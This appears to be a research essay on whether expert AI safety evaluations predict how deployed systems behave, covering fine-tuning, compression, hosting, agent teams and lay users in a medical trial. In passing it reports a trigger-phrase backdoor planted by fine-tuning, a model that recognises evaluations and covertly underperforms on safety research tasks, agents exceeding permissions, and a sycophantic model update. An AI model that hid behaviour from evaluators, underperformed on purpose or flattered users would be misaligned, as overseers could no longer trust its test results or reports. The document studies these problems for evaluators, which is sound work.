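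An automatic grader also needs checking, by comparing its verdicts with people's on a representative sample. Beyer and colleagues think 100 answers would be manageable. That is enough to reveal a badly unsuitable grader, but not to measure a small bias. If the grader agrees with people on 90 of the 100 answers, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Somebody also has to decide which people are qualified to provide the verdicts.

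The network's advice mainly covers automated tests of ability. It leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Most of the safety evaluations in the news, including Gray Swan's test for cheating, are of the kinds it leaves out. The argument from packaged software is therefore strongest for the simplest tests and weaker for those that deployers have most reason to care about. Automation can also distort the choice of test, because evaluators may prefer to measure whatever a program can easily score.

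### Deployers who test their own products

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tested finished products. The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit owned by a government agency, paired 17 organisations with 16 firms that specialise in testing AI. The products included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and an airport chatbot.

We can't learn from the pilot how well deployers test their own products, because its rules required someone else to do the testing. The organisers did not ask to see the results, but they did learn how much work was involved. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and most testers used only a few hundred cases.

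Ready-made test sets were seldom suitable, except for checking public-facing products for offensive or dangerous content. Participants in 13 of the 17 cases had trouble finding or creating relevant test data. This weakens the case for packaged software, since a company can't just run it if nobody has written the test the company needs. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* says that running tests and computing numbers "is the easy part", and that choosing the tests and interpreting the results was hard.

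But the deployer sometimes knows more about the work than the testing specialist does. A standard score for medical summaries may give every fact equal weight, so a testing specialist might accept a summary of a bowel examination that contains nine facts out of ten. If the missing fact is the number of growths, a doctor would see at once that it mattered most and that the summary could be useless without it. In pregnancy testing, the technician can do everything the lay user can, but an AI evaluation may need both a testing specialist and someone who knows the work.

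Singapore has since tried to make testing easier for companies. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, a starter kit of voluntary guidelines covers invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. A deployer that follows such a kit would have fewer decisions to make, but would still need test cases that resemble the tasks its own product performs.

Neither the pilot nor the joint exercises had specialists and untrained operators run the same evaluation on the same model, so they can't show whether lay people get less accurate results, or by how much. The evidence from specialists suggests that accuracy is more likely to be lost in tests that the operator has to choose, adapt or grade than in tests that arrive complete.

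### Misreading the reported number

A correct score can mislead a reader who doesn't know what the evaluator counted. In the third joint exercise, the two agents passed about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. An agent could fail a task by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by using its tools incorrectly. The failure rates of 54% and 77% are therefore not rates of dangerous behavior. Seah and colleagues report that agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in English because they were not competent enough to carry them out.

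The name of a measure can be just as confusing. AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which describes how well a product's answer matches its source documents. Some versions require the documents to support everything in the answer, while others require only that they not contradict it. Suppose a bank's chatbot correctly summarises a loan agreement but invents a discount that the agreement never mentions. The answer fails the first version and may pass the second. A manager who sees only a faithfulness score of 95% cannot tell whether invented discounts counted as errors.

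Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, surveyed 373 studies and argue that evaluators should report a model's abilities, its resistance to misuse and its developer's openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score. This seems sensible, because excellent documentation could raise the combined score of a model that is easy to misuse. But their argument is about measurement, and they did not test whether readers understand separate scores any better. The joint exercises and the Singapore pilot did not test readers' understanding either, so these examples show how people could make mistakes but not how often they do.

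Specialists can misjudge the numbers too. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, writes that it takes about 10,000 prompts to catch a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has only a 63% chance of appearing in 10,000 independent attempts, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000. Most of the pilot's testers used a few hundred cases. A company that tries 200 prompts and sees no failures can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 1.5%. If its chatbot answers 10,000 similar questions a day, it could still fail up to about 150 times daily.

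## Does the deployed system behave like the one that was evaluated?

A deployed system often behaves differently from the one that was evaluated, because deployers rarely run exactly the system that evaluators tested. In the 1998 pregnancy-test review, the patients tested different urine from the volunteers, so the way they used the tests did not necessarily cause their lower sensitivity. Similarly, a company may give a model new instructions, train it further, run a compressed copy or connect it to tools. Some of these changes make harmful answers several times as common, while others have little effect or make the model safer, and it is hard to predict which.

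### Two medical systems outside the laboratory

Hospitals and clinics had this problem before chatbots existed. Google built a system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues then observed nurses using it in 11 Thai clinics, where image quality was much less reliable.

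The magazine article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. In the clinics, nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. If it read 90% of the rest correctly, it gave correct readings for only about 70 of every 100 images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist on another day.

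The system's readings remained accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. But the trial excluded anyone whose eyes the nurses could not photograph. According to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), Google changed the procedure for unreadable images so that eye specialists reviewed them and patients were no longer referred automatically.

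The Epic Sepsis Model fell further short of its reported performance. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released it in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers judge such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's fact sheet reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The 2021 study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

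Part of that gap came from a different definition of a correct answer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team also excluded warnings that came after a clinician had acted. This matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

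Epic's second version did much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own patients' records. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86. But the risk score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alarm setting could miss many patients or get far too many alarms. Even with the right setting for each site, 74% to 87% of alarms were false.

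### New instructions and missing filters

The easiest thing for a deployer to change is the model's system prompt, or standing instructions. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) put the same harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with three system prompts. The model gave harmful answers to 1.8%, 4.5% and 5.5% of the requests, depending on the prompt. The lowest rate came with a prompt that told the model always to carry out users' instructions, so a prompt's wording is a poor guide to its effect.

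*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. The prompts mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse, with smaller and less consistent effects on their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The effectiveness score for pregnancy tests is based on the same distinction. Clearer prompts made models refuse more without reliably improving their judgement. A company that adds a strict prompt may therefore get fewer harmful answers but more refusals of reasonable requests, and a test that contains only harmful requests will not detect those extra refusals.

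Adding a system prompt can still be worthwhile. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a single prompt reduced a model's compliance with reworded harmful requests from 25.4% to 19.0%. For requests that made a logical case for helping, compliance fell from 59.3% to 46.2%.

Filters outside the model can also block requests, and a deployer may not have the same filters as the evaluators. *UniSAFE* (2026), a test of models that handle both text and images, found that commercial services sometimes blocked a request before the model produced anything, while none of the open-source models it tested had a working filter. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 models on biology research prompts and found that Anthropic's models refused unusually often. It attributes this more to the route by which customers reach the models than to the models themselves, an inference based mainly on nearly all the refusals carrying the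 same reason code.

Experts sometimes switch the filters off, as AISI did, which may make their figures too pessimistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether agents exceed their permissions when given a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public product's safeguards, exceeded its permissions 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its permissions in the test.

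### Further training

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more on one's own examples, usually to teach it a task or a style. It is very common, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 labelled derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and more training can partly undo this even when the new examples are harmless.

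Qi and colleagues showed the effect by training two models for one round on ordinary question-and-answer datasets. They used the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the increases.

| Model | Training data | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
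| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped only partly. With 250 to 1,000 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after training on Alpaca was about 20% to 22%, still roughly four times the original rate.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, investigated why fine-tuning makes models less safe. They fine-tuned two small models on the same kind of data, saved 150 versions, and found a substantial increase in harmful answers for every combination of model and data. When they trained one model on its own answers to the same questions, the increase almost disappeared. The increase therefore seems to come mostly from new content in the training data, and little from the training process itself.

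Chance also affects a model's safety score. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% of harmful requests under one seed and 82% under another. A company that follows a published training recipe exactly may therefore not get the published safety score.

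Later work by largely the same team is less alarming. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues trained four small models for particular jobs, such as school maths and yes-or-no questions. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two rounds of training and less common after that. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as before, the smallest was less safe on average, and the other was safer.

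They also found that some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic grader marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter is a failed answer that can't help anyone do harm. Some of the harm that researchers measure after fine-tuning may therefore not be real.

Medical models have mixed results as well:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two Qwen3 models, made by Alibaba, with versions that had medical training. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one.
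- In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), unsafe answers rose from 20.7% to 26.9% for one model, while another got only slightly worse.
- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that medical training made one family of models consistently safer and at least three others less safe.

Most of this evidence comes from small open-weight models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the percentages may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. The results still show that a safety score for the original model is weak evidence about the safety of a fine-tuned version.

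### Compression and hosting

A model stores its contents as billions of numbers, and running it is cheaper if each number takes up fewer bits. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), this compression usually makes a model less safe but can also strengthen its refusals. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) compressed only a model's working memory of the conversation, from the usual 16 bits per number, and tested several models on 320 harmful requests. Three of them are typical:

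| Model | Refusals at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 3 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Mild compression changed individual answers even where the totals barely moved. Mistral-7B refused 114 requests at 16 bits and 107 at 4 bits. The 4-bit version complied with 23 requests that the 16-bit version had refused, and refused 16 that the 16-bit version had answered. A company that compared only the totals would miss most of these changes. Running the uncompressed model twice would show how many of them are due to randomness.

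Many deployers don't know how heavily their model has been compressed, because another company hosts it. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a host may run an older version of the model its developer published, a cheaper substitute, a compressed copy or different software for generating text. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied 29 hosting companies in late 2025, of which 24 offered at least one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Models with the same name differed in speed, how much text they could take in and how they handled errors, but the study did not measure safety.

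Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, began checking the companies that host them after users reported odd test scores. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these scores to wrong settings for temperature and similar controls. It also reports a stark difference on one test between Moonshot's own service and another company's, and then similar differences at many hosts. In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a test from November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking called a tool 1,958 times on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 times on that of Fireworks, another host. Every call was correctly formatted on both, so checking the format alone would have missed the difference. Some faults have simple causes. vLLM is a project that makes software for running models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* examines problems with Kimi's tool calls and recommends copies of the model with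 updated chat templates.

Moonshot sells its own hosting, so it benefits if customers distrust its competitors, but it has published most of its tests for others to run. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. It covers settings, images, mathematics, tool calls and programming. None of the tests check whether the model refuses harmful requests, so a host could pass them all and still have changed the model's safety.

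Some resellers don't supply the model customers request. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 model services from three unofficial resellers, using a program that identifies a model by its style of answering. Eleven of the 24 failed this check, and some requests for GPT-5 seemed to go to a much cheaper Chinese model. On questions from a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

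The resellers' versions of Gemini nevertheless looked safer. Under an attack that scrambles the letters of a harmful request, the official service scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. The lower score may only mean that a weaker model failed to unscramble the request. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one reseller (0.04) than through the official service (0.02), though both figures are very low.

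### Tools and teams of agents

A model that could only describe a harmful act may be able to carry it out once it has tools. Tools also bring in web pages, emails and files that outsiders wrote, and these can contain hostile instructions of the kind Gray Swan tests. This material also makes the conversation longer. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added random text to agents' tasks and describes their refusals as unstable in long contexts. An evaluation made up of short questions would not reveal this instability.

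Several agents working together can behave very differently from one working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had each of five Anthropic models write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, with the same model in every role. Each model completed about 30 runs in each arrangement.

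The task forced a choice between safety and cost. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so if the program treated *n* of the 100 test patients, the average cost across all 100 was 500 + 35*n* dollars. The budget therefore allowed treatment for only 14 patients, but 28 had sepsis, so a program that kept to the budget could catch at most half of the cases.

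Teams usually favoured the budget more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other four models. Testing one agent therefore does not predict how a team will behave, and neither does testing a team on another task.

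Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. But the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's final score, which could have influenced its labels and exaggerated the behaviours' importance. The explanation also fitted the news task less well.

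Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change anybody's work. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points, which is more than the average gap. The study covers only Anthropic's models and tasks with a built-in conflict, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

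### What a deployer could detect by rerunning the evaluation

A deployer can detect most of these changes by running the same test on the original model and on its finished product. It can use its own prompts for this comparison, so it doesn't need the expert's private test items.

| Change | Would a rerun reveal its effect? | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt or filters | Yes | Harmless requests as well as harmful ones |
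| Further training | Usually | Somebody to read the answers as well as the grader's total |
| Compression | Partly | A comparison of the answers to each request |
| Hosting company | Yes, for the day of the test | A trusted copy to compare with, and regular repeats |
| Tools | Only if the test uses them | Tasks with the product's own tools and long documents |
| Several agents | Only if the whole team takes the test | Tasks like the team's real work |

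A deployer needs more prompts to detect a smaller rise. About 35 prompts for each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as GPT-3.5 Turbo's, from 5.5% to 31.8%. For the medical model whose unsafe answers rose from 20.7% to 26.9%, the same chance would require about 740 prompts for each version.

A host can also change the model after the evaluation, or send some requests to a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical check of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Such a check can reveal that a hosted model has changed, but the deployer would still need a safety test to learn whether the change matters.

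Behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is harder to find. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave when a request ended with three particular words. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% of the same requests with the words added. A company that downloads a model fine-tuned by a stranger could run a standard test and miss the problem.

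A model may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it, a problem that home pregnancy tests do not have. The publication Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra, much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation, and that the outside evaluator Apollo Research concluded this limited what its tests could show. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the same model did worse on some tasks when they were presented as safety research, and did not admit it. Rerunning an evaluation would not prevent a model from recognising it again.

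## Do expert-run results hold when ordinary people use the model?

Ordinary people often get much worse results from a model than specialists do when testing it without users, even if the deployer has changed nothing. Users decide which facts to give the model, how to word them and what to do about the answer, and many evaluations involve no users. In a large British trial, chatbots working alone identified the medical problem in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%. But if the concern is that a model will help someone do harm, a similar loss can make it less dangerous than expert tests suggest.

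### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Working with doctors, they wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They recruited 1,298 people in Britain, selected to resemble the country's adult population. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, said which conditions might explain them, and chose a course of action, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital.

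The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Relevant condition identified | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

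The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either question, and they may have done worse. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, participants who used a search engine named the problem more than 40% of the time, compared with an average of 35% for chatbot users. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, called that difference statistically meaningful. But the control group chose their own sources, so if the 40% covers only those who chose a search engine, they may have differed from the other participants in ways that also affected their answers.

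Accuracy fell by at least 60 percentage points for naming the condition and at least 12 for choosing what to do. The second drop was smaller partly because the models were less accurate on that question to begin with. If every participant had given the model the whole scenario and followed its advice exactly, about 44% of the choices would still have been wrong. Common sense may also help people more in choosing between a doctor and a hospital than in naming a disease.

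Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, helped pay for the trial and could gain if developers tested more models on people. The researchers state that the funders had no role in the study's design or analysis.

### Why people and chatbots did badly together

The university's announcement, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), describes three problems. Participants often did not know what information the model needed. Slight differences in how they asked produced very different answers. The answers often mixed good and bad advice, which participants found hard to tell apart.

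When the researchers tested a model alone, they gave it the whole scenario at once. Mahdi told Science News that participants tended to give the details a few at a time, and that partial or irrelevant information easily distracted the chatbots. This is a little like using a badly collected urine sample with a pregnancy test that may itself work well.

Two participants given the same scenario, bleeding on the brain, show how much wording could matter. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described suddenly getting the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised seeking immediate medical care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Following that advice could kill someone with bleeding on the brain.

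A correct answer did not always help either, because some participants ignored it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) offers some evidence that people without medical training have trouble judging a chatbot's medical advice. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, whereas the laypeople rated all of them favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 cannot represent the public, but the result fits what happened in the Oxford trial.

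It is unclear how much each problem contributed to the 60-point loss. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), the team studied only about 30 of the conversations in detail. That sample is large enough to show that these failures happen, but too small to measure precisely how much of the loss each one caused. Pike and Johnson isolated the reading of pregnancy tests by having a coordinator run every kit. A similar experiment might give people a finished answer, based on the full scenario, and ask what they would do.

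### What the trial did not measure

The trial had no group of doctors using the chatbots, so it does not measure the operator effect. It compares chatbots working alone with chatbots used by laypeople. A doctor would probably have known which symptoms to mention, but might still have left something out or rejected a correct suggestion. The difference between doctors' and laypeople's results could therefore be smaller than 60 points.

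The participants also were not ill; they were describing symptoms they had read about in a scenario. A person with a real headache could answer questions about it that the scenario did not cover. That might make real patients better at using a chatbot, although pain and fear might make them worse.

The percentages measure how often the person and the model together reached the right answer. This is different from safety, because a needless trip to hospital and a missed emergency count equally as wrong. A model could improve its score by preventing needless trips while missing just as many emergencies. The trial also concerned medical advice, so the 60-point gap can't be used to correct the results of a test for cheating or for resistance to misuse.

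The three models were among the best available in late 2024, when the study took place, but the leading models of late 2026 are several generations newer. More medical knowledge could not have closed most of the gap, because the models already identified nearly every condition when they had the full facts. To close it, newer models would have to get better at asking for missing facts and giving clear advice. The Oxford team told Reuters that it plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time.

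### A chatbot that asks the questions

A study by Google suggests that giving the model better instructions can recover some of the lost accuracy, even with an old model. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) offered a symptom-checking chatbot to users of the Fitbit health app. The 13,917 participants described their own symptoms and were randomly assigned to five versions with different prompts. In one version, users led the conversation, as they do with most chatbots. In the other four, the chatbot interviewed them before giving its final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these four used the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and two let the model choose its own.

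The researchers compared the chatbot's diagnoses with those that participants later reported getting from a doctor or other clinician. Clinicians reviewed 517 of these cases and counted the chatbot as right if the reported diagnosis was among its top five. It was right 77.5% of the time with the doctors' questions and 72.1% with its own, a difference that chance could explain. Each of the four interviewing versions did significantly better than the one that users led. Breda and colleagues report an average improvement of 27.57%. The user-led version would therefore have been right about 59% of the time if the improvement is relative, or about 47% if it is in percentage points.

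These results all came from changing the prompt of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already well behind the best models when the study ended in April 2026. The interview spares users from working out which symptoms matter, just as a digital pregnancy test spares them from judging a faint line.

However, Google's study scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. A user could be given a list of five that includes the right diagnosis and still believe one of the other four. The reference diagnoses were also self-reported, and they came only from people who had seen a clinician. Google's result therefore doesn't contradict Oxford's. It supports the finding that users often leave out information the model needs, but it doesn't test whether they can use the answer.

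Users with medical training can benefit a great deal from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a trial in which 34 students worked with a model and 34 worked without one. Students with the model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of the students with the model chose correctly, compared with none of the others.

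These students probably knew which findings to mention and could recognise a plausible answer. But the trial had no untrained group, and its cases were much more specialised than Oxford's, so we can't tell from the two trials how much of the difference was due to training. The students' gain may have been large partly because they had little chance of diagnosing such diseases unaided. In Oxford's scenarios, a search engine helped people about as much as a chatbot did.

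### Newer models and emergency advice

Most tests of newer health chatbots have not involved real users, and their results depend heavily on how the evaluator asks for the answer. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The study used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations, and reported that the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. When friends or relatives in a borderline case played down the symptoms, the service's advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.

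The 52% comes from a small part of the test. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined the test in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* and point out that only four of the 60 cases were unambiguous emergencies. Each of the four had 16 variations, which produced 64 answers, and 33 of those were not urgent enough. The original test also made the model choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions, which is not how people use a health chatbot.

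Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of the same four emergencies to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in different formats:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies given too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

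The natural wording made little difference when the model had to choose a letter. The failure rate rose when the model could answer in its own words, but the advice did not necessarily become more dangerous. In every free-text failure, the model recommended seeing someone the same day, and the AI graders matched this to seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to the emergency department at once.

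An earlier experiment by the same group, on a case of severe asthma, found the opposite. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 0 and 25. The two Claude models were right every time in both formats. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a more natural format will make a model look better or worse.

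In 60% of the free-text answers, the model's advice to seek more urgent care also depended on something the patient should check or report. Such advice can be excellent if the patient notices that her breathing is getting worse and acts on it, but useless if she does not, and a test without a patient cannot show which will happen.

The models in this re-examination were much newer than those in the Oxford study, and in the original format they gave acceptable advice on about 82% of the 60 cases. This result is for models alone, on different cases, so it can't show whether ordinary people now get better advice than the Oxford participants did.

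### Simulated users

Trials with real people are slow and expensive, so developers often have an AI model play the user. Bean and colleagues had AI models play patients, and also looked at the chatbots' scores on multiple-choice medical questions. Neither the simulations nor the scores predicted when a chatbot would fail with real people.

Simulated users have similar weaknesses. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people who carried out 165 tasks with AI agents against 31 models playing the user. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and they showed little of real users' frustration or vagueness. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback, so a developer relying on them could overestimate both how often an agent succeeds and how satisfied people are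 with it.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on tasks for a shop's customer service agent. The simulations made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, so developers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users were least like real users who spoke African American or Indian English, so a product tested only with simulations might fail some groups of customers more often than its developer expects.

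These two studies measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they behaved safely. But a safety test that relies on a simulated user also needs to be checked against real people, especially if the danger arises when someone is confused, upset or unclear.

### Unreliable answers without a lay user

Some apparent user mistakes may come from the model's inconsistency. If a model gives different advice when someone writes "terrible" instead of "worst", a specialist could get the wrong answer too. Evaluators can't measure how often this happens if they ask each question once, in one wording.

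Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of inconsistency on questions that most people can answer easily. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question several times.

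The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. For each of the 136 families of question variants, they also got at least one correct answer in four tries, so they had the necessary ability. But when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, equivalent to being unreliable on about 19 families. Individual models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

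A fall of this size can happen even if the single-try score was accurate. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It will answer a question correctly four times in a row about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and sixteen times in a row about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). If it instead always fails the same 3% of questions and gets the rest right, its score will stay at 97% however many times each question is repeated. The single-try score is the same in both cases, so a deployer can't use it to work out which kind of model they have.

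Weaker models lost far more. One solved nearly 99% of the families on at least one try but only 18.6% consistently. A company that chose this model after seeing it succeed once on each task would find it unreliable on most of them.

Kelly and colleagues built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once in four attempts. The test therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and the 85.8% doesn't estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the remaining errors, and a user who only types text would not encounter those. The questions also test ability rather than safety. Still, the models lost about 11 percentage points with no untrained person involved. Some of the loss in the Oxford trial might likewise have remained if doctors had typed the questions.

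### Problems that appeared after release

OpenAI missed a serious fault in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, even though it had tried the update on ordinary users as well as in its own tests. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25. Two days later the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

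OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company's automatic tests of behaviour generally gave good results. In an A/B test, a small share of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

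Here the experts' impressions were a better guide than the users' reactions, which complicates the lesson of the Oxford trial. Testing a model with ordinary people is not enough if the developer measures only whether they like it, because people may well like a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the update's training signals. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating, so behaviour that the training had encouraged was likely to score well.

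The company did not require a test for flattery before a release. Its safety evaluations concentrated on what a malicious user might do with the model, but in this case the user meant no harm and was the person at risk. Running those evaluations more carefully would not have revealed the problem, because they did not measure flattery.

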